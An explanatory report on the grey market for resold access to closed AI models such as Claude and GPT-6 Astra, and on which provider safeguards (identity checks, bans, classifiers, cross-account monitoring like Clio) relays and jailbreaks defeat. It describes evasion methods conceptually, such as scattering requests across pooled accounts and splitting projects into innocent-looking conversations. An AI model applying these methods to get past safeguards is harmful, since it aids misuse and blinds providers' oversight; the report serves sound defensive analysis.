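# Whether resold access and jailbreaks let attackers get around the safeguards on closed AI models

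## What stands between an attacker and a closed model?

A closed model is an AI model that people can use only through the servers of the company that runs it. The language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are closed. The company, known as the provider, sells access to the model but does not release its parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it.

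Safeguards are the measures providers take, from written policies to account bans, to stop people from using closed models to write malware, plan a biological attack or do other harm. Attackers can get past them in two ways. They can obtain access they should not have, for instance through an unauthorised reseller, or they can use a jailbreak, which is a request worded so that the model does what it should refuse. People disagree about how much protection remains against attackers who do both. The question became more important in September 2026, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its *Safety overview* (2026). With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

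### How a request travels

A customer types a question into an app, or a program sends one through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software use the model. Either way, the request goes to the provider's servers with credentials that tie it to an account. The model runs on those servers, which send back its answer.

Every request and answer passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can read them, block them and close the account behind them. It can also fix a weakness once for all customers. The publisher of an open-weight model loses these powers once someone downloads the model. The publisher can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone who has the file can alter that training, and the publisher receives no record of how they use the model.

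The provider's view is also limited, because the provider sees only an account and a text and has to infer who is using the account. Some customers reach Claude through cloud companies, authorised resellers or other firms' products, so the account may belong to a business with thousands of users. Anthropic therefore advises businesses that build on its API to store an ID with each call, and to consider giving each user their own ID, so that the business can trace whoever breaks the rules.

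### The safeguards, in the order a request meets them

The first safeguard is a contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds everyone who submits inputs to its products. It forbids weapons development, malware and fraud, among other things. It also forbids common ways of getting around safeguards, such as jailbreaking without permission, using another account to evade a ban, and reselling access through unauthorised channels. Training another model on Claude's outputs, known as distillation, also requires Anthropic's permission. A policy by itself stops only people who want to remain customers in good standing, but it lets Anthropic warn, throttle, suspend or cut off an account on suspicion.

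Providers' contracts can restrict access by region. Companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran cannot buy Anthropic's commercial services, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Some bought access through foreign subsidiaries, so Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any business more than 50% owned by companies with headquarters in an excluded region, wherever it operates. Anthropic worried that governments could compel such businesses to serve military or intelligence agencies, and that the businesses could use distillation to advance their own AI. Enforcing the rule depends on the provider being able to tell where a customer is and who owns it. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, writes that Anthropic collects a phone number, an overseas credit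 card and a matching billing address as evidence at registration. Qian also describes a trade that exists to supply these.

An identity check demands stronger proof. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a customer must present a physical government photo ID, not a photocopy or digital ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic asks for this only in certain cases, such as access to particular capabilities or a routine integrity check. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a worked example of how a developer could argue that its safeguards suffice, relies on identity checks only to make it hard for someone who has lost an account to open another, and trying to do so should attract suspicion. These checks assume that the person who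 verified the account is the one using it, so anyone who rents or steals a verified account can get around them without forging documents.

Once a request reaches the model, the next safeguard is refusal training. The developer has trained the model itself to decline harmful requests, so this safeguard applies however access is sold. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes training Claude to recognise attempts to produce malicious code or fraudulent content, and to discuss subjects such as self-harm with care when a flat refusal would be wrong. Refusal training is weak when the wording of a request doesn't reveal its harmful purpose. A poisoner can type the same question as a chemistry teacher and claim to be one.

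Classifiers are separate models or probes that check the traffic. In Clymer and colleagues' design, one classifier reads each request before the model does, and a second reads the request and the answer together; either can block. Anthropic runs several at once, each for a different kind of harm, and can also add instructions that steer the model's answer instead of blocking it. Classifiers depend on danger being visible in the material they inspect. They can also block or flag harmless requests, and these false positives are hard to avoid in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes blocks on ransomware development, which has almost no defensive use, but also on high-risk work more generally. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate activity by mistake, according to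 Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Some misuse looks innocent when each request is viewed alone, so providers monitor across conversations and accounts. Anthropic's software summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can reveal, for example, an automated influence operation. Its staff also look for unusual spikes in account activity and watch hacker forums. Qian cites a case in which Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam because their prompts had a similar structure. This monitoring works when enough of an operation runs through accounts that the provider can connect. A patient attacker who spreads small, dissimilar requests across unrelated accounts leaves the provider with much less evidence.

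Developers ban accounts based on what classifiers and monitoring find. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a hypothetical developer suspends an account that keeps making suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. In the worst cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Bans work only if accounts are scarce, because a ban is just a nuisance to an attacker who can get a cheap replacement the same day.

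Unlike the other measures, vetted access loosens safeguards for approved customers. This lets a provider be stricter with everyone else, because professionals whose work gets blocked can apply for access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and attest to their own security controls. They must normally also let Anthropic retain data so that it can look for misuse. Individuals can get only the Defense tier, while Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation that seeks the Specialized tier. OpenAI's counterpart, Daybreak, considers an applicant's identity, trustworthiness, risk and intended use. Its Blue tier reduces refusals on several models for verified defensive work but leaves Astra's standard safeguards in place. The Red tier requires stronger verification and reduces refusals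 on Astra too.

Such schemes depend on approved customers keeping their access to themselves. Anthropic weighs the risk that capabilities could be diverted, and it can narrow or withdraw a grant of access. A stolen API key, the secret string that identifies a program to the provider, would be more useful to an attacker if it came from a vetted account than from an ordinary one. Defense customers must stop using API keys by 15 December 2026, and until then their keys expire every seven days.

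### Two kinds of evasion

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes three kinds of safeguard in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Access safeguards keep attackers away from the system, system safeguards prevent harmful behaviour when attackers already have access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. Methods of evasion can be grouped the same way, into those that defeat controls on who is using the model, such as regional limits, identity checks and bans, and those that defeat controls on what the model will do, mainly refusal training and classifiers. Monitoring involves both kinds of control, since it looks at behaviour and often leads to action against an account.

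Suppose a provider sells its model only in France and has trained it never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A reader in Canada who wants to know the ending needs both a French account and a prompt that gets the model to reveal it. If she borrows her French cousin's account and asks directly, the model declines to answer. If she finds a working prompt on a forum but has no account, she can't send it to the model. And if the provider closes her cousin's account after her first few clumsy attempts, she needs another account as well.

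Failed jailbreaks get accounts banned, so a cheap supply of accounts makes jailbreaking cheaper. Clymer and colleagues propose measurements that include this effect. Their red team, the people paid to break the safeguards, keeps its accounts during the test, but the evaluators add time to the team's score whenever the provider would have banned it. A separate team works out how much time to add by finding ways around the identity check.

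Many people need only one kind of evasion. A programmer in Shanghai who wants help with ordinary code needs only access, because the model does not refuse such requests. A teenager in a supported country already has access and needs only a jailbreak. A laboratory that distils a model can ask questions that each look harmless, so refusal training does little to stop it and the provider has to rely on access controls and monitoring.

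### The attackers

A safeguard that stops one attacker may have no effect on another. The types below are a rough grouping based on judgement, and real cases don't always fit neatly into one.

| Attacker | Money | Skill | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious individual | The price of a subscription | Copies jailbreaks that others publish | Hours or days |
| Criminal group | Whatever the crime will repay | Often good at fraud and stolen accounts, uneven with models | Lasts while the work pays |
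| Terrorist cell | Limited | Often little in the relevant science | Possibly months, under constant risk of arrest |
| State service | Ample | Expert, or able to hire experts | Years |
| Rival laboratory | Ample | Expert in AI | Months, and it needs answers in bulk |

Clymer and colleagues define an attacker at the lower end of the range, the "novice actor," as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. A novice counts as making an attempt only after spending more than two weeks on it. Their argument doesn't cover stronger attackers, so when a provider claims that its safeguards are adequate, it matters which attackers the claim covers.

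An attacker's skill may matter more than money. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests safeguards, looked for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on most harmful requests in a domain. It reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that, for some models, an expert attacker found about ten times as many as a low-effort one.

Most buyers in the grey market, the trade in access that breaks providers' terms, are probably none of the five. Qian describes professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists who want a better tool at a lower price. She worries that a terrorist could plausibly use the same methods to reach a model without being traced. If so, the many harmless buyers also make the rare dangerous one harder to spot.

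### When a safeguard counts as working

Uplift is what an attacker gains from a model beyond what he could get as easily elsewhere. The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described measuring it by comparing what bad actors can do with an AI system against what they can do with existing tools such as internet search. A jailbreak that yields a page from a textbook defeats the safeguard but gives almost no uplift.

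Clymer and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. They write the yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D the expected damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model available minus the risk with no model at all. Safeguards enter through p(t). If an attacker can make Q useful requests a day to an unprotected model, then r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time that evasion costs him.

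In a hypothetical case, an attacker needs 200 answers and can use ten a day, so an unprotected model would get him there in 20 days. Safeguards add 60 days of failed jailbreaks and replaced accounts, for a total of 80. If he could have got equally far in 70 days with a library and a search engine, the model gave him no uplift, even though he eventually got an answer to every request.

Delay also gives the provider time to act. In one simulation with example parameters, Clymer and colleagues assumed that all safeguards failed at once, and the risk took three months to cross the chosen threshold. A developer able to respond within a month would have been in time. They call their approach a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and concede that the argument is hard to make where a few answers can cause serious harm or where the harm comes quickly. The formula also assumes that the AI model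 changes only the attacker's time.

Attackers also risk exposure. FAR.AI expects that when one model refuses an attacker, they will try several others until they find a weak one, give up, or attract the attention of security staff. Each failed attempt on a closed model can leave the provider with a record, perhaps including the attacker's name.

A safeguard that can be bypassed is still useful if it makes an attack harder or more expensive, delays it, or exposes the attacker, by enough to matter to that particular attacker. An identity check may deter a terrorist cell that fears arrest, but it would hardly hinder a state service with a supply of other people's passports.

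## How is access resold, and how large is the trade?

Someone whom a provider has shut out can pay a relay instead of forging a passport or stealing an account. A relay is an unauthorised service that forwards its customers' requests to the provider through accounts it controls. Qian traced the supply chain behind Chinese relays for the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes the business from the victims' side. Lenhard, a software engineer, was working on an AI gateway, a service that passes requests on to various models, when people began opening accounts in bulk to collect its free credits. He looked for the source of the abuse and found a Chinese forum where relay operators openly discuss their methods.

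The two accounts agree on most points, but neither is an audit. Qian relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, as *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* points out, and some of her claims have not been independently verified. Lenhard relies heavily on what sellers advertise and what forum users say about themselves.

### From account merchant to customer

A relay's customers connect their software to the relay's server instead of Anthropic's and pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The server, which is outside China, sends each request to Anthropic from one of the relay's own accounts and passes the answer back. Lawful aggregators such as OpenRouter forward requests in much the same way, but they have agreements with the providers and charge standard prices.

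The supply chain starts with merchants who register accounts in bulk or buy them from others. Other traders supply these merchants with the phone numbers and payment cards needed for registration and, where Anthropic asks for an identity check, with real people willing to pass it. Lenhard places a wholesaler between the account merchants and the relay. The wholesaler pools dozens or hundreds of accounts, spreads requests across them and moves traffic to other accounts when a provider flags one. The relay sells this access to consumers, with a price list, invoices and customer support in Chinese.

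Some of the relay's customers are resellers who buy access wholesale and repackage it for individuals on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. Qian had already described this retail trade in 2025 in *How to Use Banned US Models in China*.

Almost nobody runs the whole chain, so a provider that removes one operator leaves the others in business. If Anthropic closes every account a relay uses, the account merchants still have accounts to sell and the customers still want Claude, so either the relay buys more accounts or a competitor picks up its customers. Qian says a replacement can be running within hours. 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a column for ZDNet Korea, mentions traders who specialise in replacing banned accounts within 24 hours.

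Sellers can also enter the trade easily, and customers can easily switch suppliers. Almost every relay that Lenhard examined runs on one of two open-source programs, which many companies use lawfully to share their own accounts among staff. Price-comparison sites list the relays, so a customer whose relay disappears can find another the same day.

Chinese law probably adds to the fragmentation, because it gives operators a reason to stay small. AI services, including relays, are illegal in China unless they have filed with the authorities and undergone a security assessment. Most small relays escape punishment, according to Qian, but the risk grows with the size of the business.

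However, the layers are not always separate. Lenhard found that many operators run both a pool and a relay, so closing one operator can remove two links at once. Not all operators are small traders. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused the Chinese AI developer MiniMax of running a relay network through an undisclosed shell company. The ZDNet Korea columnist, who discloses that he is MiniMax's partner for the South Korean market, writes that Anthropic also said the relay sold its own and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's.

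All these businesses need accounts, so a provider that made accounts scarce would hurt every relay at once, whereas closing a single relay mostly helps its competitors.

### Where cheap access comes from

Providers bill API customers by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Relays sell tokens far below the official price, so somebody else usually pays part of the cost.

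Resold access often comes from free credit that companies give away. Anthropic gives new API accounts $5 of credit, and account merchants register accounts in bulk to collect it. Cloud companies can offer more. Okta, an identity security company, examined a service that openly said its low prices came from free bonuses, such as the $100 credit that Amazon's cloud offers on accounts for Bedrock, its service for using AI models. The Hacker News reported that the service adds such accounts to a pool and sends each customer's request to one of them.

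Flat-rate subscriptions are another source. A heavy user of Anthropic's $200-a-month Max plan gets tokens that would cost far more through the API. A reseller can divide one plan among many customers by giving each an hourly quota, so that the plan runs near its limit for much of the month. Resellers also buy unused quota from account holders. These arrangements break the provider's terms but don't require theft.

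Resellers also exploit corporate and university discounts. Some have created shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States that sign enterprise agreements with Anthropic or Amazon, according to DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, which relays a South Korean newspaper's report. An enterprise agreement presumably costs the reseller more than a batch of free accounts, but it makes the traffic look like that of an ordinary business customer.

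Start-ups supply credit too. Many receive grants of credit for AI models or cloud services, and some don't use them up. Founders have long swapped leftover credits among themselves. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) describes people who have made a business of buying and reselling them. After friends forwarded him brokers' offers, Lenhard wrote to several brokers. One claimed it could supply $100,000 of usage a day. It gave him a server address for his requests rather than API keys, so in effect it was also running a relay.

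The credits often have an expiry date, which helps explain why their owners sell at a loss. An owner who won't use the credits in time can still recover some money by selling them. In one Reddit post, the seller offered $10,000 of OpenAI credit that would expire in November 2026.

Some buyers of brokered credit will not know where it came from. Several sites attribute their discounts to bulk purchases, and one advertises 40% off every model. Lenhard doubts this explanation because, in his experience, only a provider's very largest customers could hope for such discounts, but he has no proof that these sites buy from start-ups. The site advertising 40% off also publishes a data processing agreement for customers who must comply with European privacy law, so a small European company could easily take it for an ordinary supplier.

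Payment fraud moves the cost of access to card issuers, cardholders and the companies that accepted the payment. Some abusers use up their tokens and then ask the card company to reverse the charge. Others register with stolen cards, which makes the account almost free for the reseller. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from stolen or fraudulent cards. She suspects that the operations using such cards share some staff and infrastructure with those using milder methods.

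Relays can also use a business's model access without buying it or stealing a password. Lenhard describes relays that send their customers' requests through companies' support chatbots, which will answer questions on any subject if nobody has restricted them. Others use consumer applications that include a model. In both cases the company behind the chatbot or application pays for the tokens. Willison (2026), an independent software developer who summarised Lenhard's findings, writes that he has been cautious about making his own AI applications public.

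When a thief uses a stolen API key or cloud account, the customer who owns it gets the bill. Security researchers began reporting this kind of theft in 2024 under the name "LLMjacking", after large language models (LLMs). Thieves may use the access themselves, as a Russian-speaking hacker did in one of Anthropic's September 2026 cases, according to unwire.hk. They may also resell it, as Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of doing.

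It is hard to say how much resold access depends on stolen keys. A relay's pool can mix stolen keys with free accounts and shared subscriptions, while the customer sees only one address and one price. The relay's customer count and discount don't reveal the mix either.

### What a dollar of usage costs

Lenhard gives an example from a price-comparison site. The package on offer provides usage that would cost $3,333 at Anthropic's official prices, and the relay charges 425 RMB for it:

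425 RMB ÷ $3,333 ≈ 0.13 RMB per dollar of usage

His page wrongly presents the result as "$0.13" of official usage per $1 spent. The 0.13 is actually the price, in RMB, of a dollar's worth of official usage. The page's wording would mean that customers pay almost eight times the official price.

At about 7 RMB to the dollar, the package costs about $61, or 1.8 cents per dollar of usage, a discount of about 98%. The corrected figure fits Lenhard's other data, in which the cheapest relay has a median discount of 97.8%.

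Free credits alone can't easily explain such a low price. At $5 of credit per account, a relay would need 667 new accounts to supply the package, and it would lose money unless each cost less than about 9 cents, including the phone number. With $100 cloud bonuses, it would need 34 accounts at less than $1.80 each. At the package's price, a $200 subscription would have to yield about $11,000 of usage, valued at API prices, to break even. At the usual price Qian reports, 1 RMB per dollar of usage, it would have to yield only $1,400.

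The cheapest relays therefore probably rely on fraud, deliver less than they advertise or have another source of income. Several Chinese developers say that the real profit comes from selling records of customers' conversations, and that the cheap tokens are there to attract customers. Qian had not been able to verify how common this was when she wrote.

Advertised discounts vary with the kind of access:

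| Offer | Discount from official price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cheapest relays on Lenhard's list | 94–98% | Lenhard |
| Service that Okta examined | 85–95% | The Hacker News |
| Usual price at Chinese relays | 70–90% | Qian |
| Marketplace for unused credits | 30–80% | Lenhard |
| Site that claims to buy in bulk | 40% | Lenhard |

Start-up credits may cost more than access bought with a stolen card because the credits' owners expect a share of the price.

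Customers can save less than the advertised discount. Some relays secretly answer with a cheaper model than the customer chose. They may also make customers use more tokens for the same work. Providers charge much less for earlier parts of a conversation that are still temporarily cached, but a relay that keeps switching accounts loses the cache, so the customer pays the full rate again. If a relay offers 90% off but its customers need twice as many tokens, they pay 20% of the official price instead of 10%. Qian notes that an outsider can't easily tell whether a relay wastes tokens by accident or on purpose.

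Relay prices suggest that accounts remained plentiful after Anthropic began asking some users for identity checks in April 2026. A serious shortage should have forced relays to charge more, but Lenhard found discounts of over 94% in June, and Okta's service was still advertising up to 95% off in August. This evidence is weak because no one has published prices for the same relays before and after April, and the checks apply only to some users.

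### Counting sellers and customers

The most widely repeated figure is about one office building in Haidian, a Beijing district with many universities and technology companies. Six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to Claude and other American models, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. The outlet attributes this estimate to one of the building's occupants.

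Others repeated the story without the attribution. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026), for example, reports about six tenants without mentioning the occupant. Even if the number is right, it is weak evidence about other buildings. Resellers may cluster in Haidian because their customers work nearby, and a journalist would naturally choose a building where the trade was conspicuous.

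An estimate of the number of resellers in China has changed in a similar way. The ZDNet Korea column credits The Information with a figure of thousands to tens of thousands. DT Next, which had the story third-hand, gives only "tens of thousands". The upper end of the original range could be ten times the lower or more. The total also depends on what counts as a reseller, since a company that runs a pool of several hundred accounts and a student who resells part of one subscription could each count as one.

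Lenhard gives a more concrete count, tracking 49 relays by name and comparing their prices. At least that many relays advertise publicly, and Qian describes many small, short-lived projects that such a list would tend to miss. However, the 49 relays may not all be independent sources of access, because several may buy from the same pool. Closing that pool would temporarily disrupt every relay that buys from it.

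Okta obtained the best customer figure, which covers only one service. A configuration error exposed the service's status page, which showed 881 users, 872 of them active. The operator had not meant to publish these numbers, so they are more credible than a figure in an advertisement. Since 99% of users were listed as active, "active" probably means that the operator had not disabled their accounts, rather than that they had used the service recently. An account could also belong to a secondary reseller with customers of its own, or to somebody who signed up twice.

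The Hacker News gives an estimate of nearly 970 users for a similar service. Together the two would have about 1,850, which gives a useful sense of the scale of individual sellers. Okta found both among more than half a dozen services advertised on cybercrime forums and messaging platforms. They may differ greatly from the relays that Chinese developers find through price-comparison sites, so multiplying 881 by 49, or by ten thousand, would not give a meaningful total.

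In February 2026 Anthropic reported that a single proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. The figure shows how large one operation's supply can become, but not how many customers it has, because dozens of people may share an account and one person's requests may pass through many accounts.

The apparent location of Claude's users gives some indirect evidence of the trade. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and Qian hints that Chinese customers account for part of this. Relays and VPNs (services that make traffic appear to come from another place) often have servers there. But Singapore is also a rich city with many technology companies and regional offices, and nobody has separated its residents' use from traffic that passes through.

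Estimates of the trade's value in money are no more reliable. One user on the forum Lenhard read called the distillation business alone a "multi-billion RMB industry chain", but gave no evidence. Lenhard guesses that sellers are offering "tens of millions", presumably of dollars, in brokered credits. One marketplace let him enter listings for $200,000 of OpenAI credit and $10,000 of Anthropic credit, which were still awaiting approval when he wrote. Sellers may not have all the credit they list, and the same credit could appear on several sites.

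The broker's claim of $100,000 a day shows why it is hard to estimate the size of the trade. At that rate, a single seller would get through $10 million of credit in 100 days, a large part of what Lenhard thinks the whole market has on offer. The broker may have been exaggerating or describing a spending limit that it rarely reaches, or Lenhard's guess may be much too low.

Only providers have the data needed to calculate a reliable total, and even they would first have to identify which accounts belong to relays. Public evidence does show that the trade is well organised. It supports specialised wholesalers, price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes that pay people to bring in customers, all of which would make little sense if there were only a handful of sellers.

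### Who buys, and why

One reason is that many programmers in China want Claude in particular and cannot buy it from Anthropic. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for generating code and were eager to try each new version. These interviews support Qian's description of the customers, which she based on informal conversations. Lawfare also reports that ordinary users help to finance the trade, but its list of these users matches Qian's so closely that it probably isn't independent evidence.

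Price has become just as important. An AI agent working through a large body of code reads files, tries changes and reads the results, so it uses many more tokens and costs more than a chatbot answering a programmer's few questions a day. Qian points out that money for AI is scarce across much of China, in university groups and even in leading laboratories. Many of these buyers would want a relay's discount even if Anthropic opened its service to them.

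Businesses also buy resold access. Lenhard mentions small start-ups and medium-sized software companies, while Qian describes firms that use relays for internal work, and developers who build resold access into their own products. Users of these products may not know that a relay handles their requests, and they would not appear in a count of the relay's customers.

Some buyers want the answers as training material. AI laboratories in China have reached Claude through commercial services that resell access, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Qian argues that American officials and Anthropic have given these laboratories too much prominence and have treated relays as built for distillation, when a much larger market of ordinary users keeps them in business. The two views are partly compatible, because a laboratory that wants millions of answers can buy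 from the same relay as a student. But a laboratory may use far more tokens than thousands of students, so it could account for a tiny share of customers and a large share of traffic. No public figures show either share.

The size of the trade is a poor measure of malicious use. If more students bought cheap coding help, the trade would grow even if the number of attackers stayed the same. Relays could also lose most of their customers, for instance because Chinese models caught up, and still serve the few people who want to plan an attack anonymously. Okta lists privacy and anonymity among the reasons for using such services, alongside cost and restrictions on access, but its count of 881 users doesn't show what they asked for.

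## Which safeguards does resold access remove?

If a relay's customer asks for help with an attack, the request looks to the provider like any other from the relay's account. Safeguards that depend on knowing the customer therefore mostly fail, but those that check the text still work.

The usage policy doesn't bind the relay's customer, because he never agreed to it. The relay operator did agree to it, but is already breaking it. Qian points out that regional limits fail because the provider sees the relay's internet address instead of the customer's. If the account ever went through an identity check, it identified whoever registered the account rather than the customer.

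Refusal training and classifiers work as usual if the relay passes the request unaltered to the model the customer chose. If Claude would refuse a request from a direct subscriber, it would also refuse that request when it comes through a relay. Qian overstates the relay operator's role when she writes that the operator, and not the provider, controls inference (the running of the model) for these customers, since what the operator controls is the route requests take to the model.

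A relay customer also normally faces the safeguards meant for the general public, because he cannot apply for vetted access in his own name. There may be exceptions. Anthropic lists security research programmes, along with educational accounts and start-ups, among the routes people most commonly exploit to set up fraudulent accounts, but it doesn't say whether any of those accounts had reduced safeguards. If some did, a relay that obtained them would be selling access with weaker classifiers as well as anonymity.

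Resold access makes account history lose most of its value. A provider would normally treat a customer's tenth suspicious request more severely than the first, but the first nine may have gone through other accounts. Banning an account also does little to stop the customer, since the relay switches to another account and the customer may never notice.

The operator has to replace a banned account, which gives him a reason to drop customers who attract attention. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. One relay disabled the researchers' key after a safety refusal, and did the same to two more keys. The researchers don't know why, and their questions were harmless. If many operators act this way, relay customers do face a crude form of ban, though they can switch to another relay.

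### Monitoring across accounts

Relays interfere with monitoring in two ways when many customers share an account. First, the account's traffic looks like that of a busy software company, with code, translations and homework mixed together, so a few alarming requests are a tiny part of the total. Second, the provider can't tell whether those requests came from one person or several. Anthropic advises businesses to attach a user ID to each call for this reason, but a relay operator has no motive to do so honestly.

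The relay can also spread one customer's requests over many accounts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a provider bans any account after three suspicious requests in a month, and an attacker makes 40. Using only his own account, he would be banned after the third. If a relay scatters the 40 at random over 50 accounts, each account receives fewer than one on average, and only about two accounts reach three. The provider bans those two, and the attacker continues through the other 48. Real relays do have some reason to keep a customer on one account, since switching loses the cache.

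A classifier can still check a whole conversation when its requests are scattered across accounts, because software that uses a model through an API normally resends the earlier part of the conversation with each new request. To hide his purpose, the attacker has to divide the project into separate conversations that each look innocent, then combine the answers himself. That takes some understanding of the subject, which a novice may not have.

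Clio, the Anthropic system that caught the search-engine spammers, looks for such connections by grouping conversations with similar meanings. Anthropic's paper *Clio* (2024) explains that staff using the system for safety work can trace a suspicious group back to the accounts and review the conversations before banning anyone.

Qian argues that relays undermine Clio because banned users can return through new accounts. She adds that an attacker who splits a dangerous project into innocuous stages, and sends each through a different account, leaves a much fainter pattern than the spammers did.

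Anthropic's own paper supports her on the second point. *Clio* says that the system finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it can't be used to spot a single case of extreme misuse. It can also miss harm that someone spreads subtly over requests to different models. The system did not cover some accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose agreements prevent Anthropic from retaining their data.

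But such systems can detect relays. Clio led Anthropic to several high-traffic accounts that turned out to be reselling Claude, a case that Qian leaves out. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) credits Clio and a related summarising method with helping Anthropic investigate real misuse, at a time when some users had begun to run networks of social media bots with its models.

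The best counter-evidence comes from February 2026, when Anthropic attributed three distillation campaigns to named Chinese laboratories. One of the relay networks involved mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers to make detection harder. Anthropic still identified the laboratories from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In one campaign, the accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. Anthropic also used the metadata to identify individual researchers.

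The smallest of these campaigns, though, involved more than 150,000 exchanges, over 750 times as many as an attacker who needs 200 answers. Their operators also kept asking for the same kinds of answer. An attacker with a small and varied set of questions gives the provider far less evidence to detect. Providers publish the networks they find, so we can't tell from the public record how many they have missed.

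### Does the customer get the model he paid for?

A relay might not forward the request to the advertised model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether this happens with relays that academics use. Most of the team work at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. They published the audit in March 2026 and have since revised it.

The team looked for the addresses of relays, which they call shadow APIs, in the code accompanying papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for other projects that used the same addresses. They found 17 relays, which appeared in the code of 187 papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the relays, and four of the 17 have since closed.

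Zhang and colleagues audited only three relays in depth, choosing popular, public ones that sold a wide range of models. Several accounts misreport the number audited, including Qian's, who writes that it was all 17. Results from these three can't be generalized to the other 14, let alone to the whole trade.

Between September and December 2025, the team compared eight models at each relay with the official versions. Each model at a relay counted as one endpoint, for a total of 24. The team used a fingerprinting program that sends a model a set of questions and compares its answers with the profiles of known models. Eleven endpoints, or 45.83%, matched the wrong model. Another three matched the right one but differed substantially from the official version.

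| Model advertised | Relay A | Relay E | Relay H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Correct |
| GPT-5-mini | Correct | Correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Correct | Gemma-2-9B |
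| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

Only some of the failures point to a cheap replacement. Four endpoints matched a small open-weight model (Qwen, GLM or Gemma), but another four matched a larger or newer model from the same company as the advertised one. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so they matter less to a question about closed models. Seven of the 18 endpoints advertised as closed models, from OpenAI and Google, failed.

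The two relays that failed the GPT-5 fingerprint test still scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the size of GLM-4-9B, solved 3.33% of the same problems in the team's test, so the relays are very unlikely to have sent every request to such a small model. They may have used it for some requests and GPT-5 for others, or the fingerprint result may be wrong.

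When Zhang and colleagues tested the program on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones only 3% of the time. Real relays may be harder to judge. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) can change a model's answers enough for some tests to falsely report a substitution.

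The largest drop in quality involved Gemini 2.5 Flash. The official version scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while the three relays' versions scored about 37%. The fingerprint was correct at all three relays, although Qian cites this as a case of model swapping. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the relays served the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money. Oddly, the three relays are run separately, yet their scores fell by almost the same amount. They may have had the same supplier, but the audit can't show whether they did.

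The team also tested safety on three of the models, using two standard collections of harmful requests and four published jailbreaks. Another model scored how harmful the answers were. Under one jailbreak, relay A's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 on the first collection and the official version scored 0.02. The paper says harmfulness rose to nearly twice the official value, apparently based on these two scores. On the second collection, the scores were 0.05 and 0.01. All four scores are close to zero, so the absolute differences are small even where the ratios are large.

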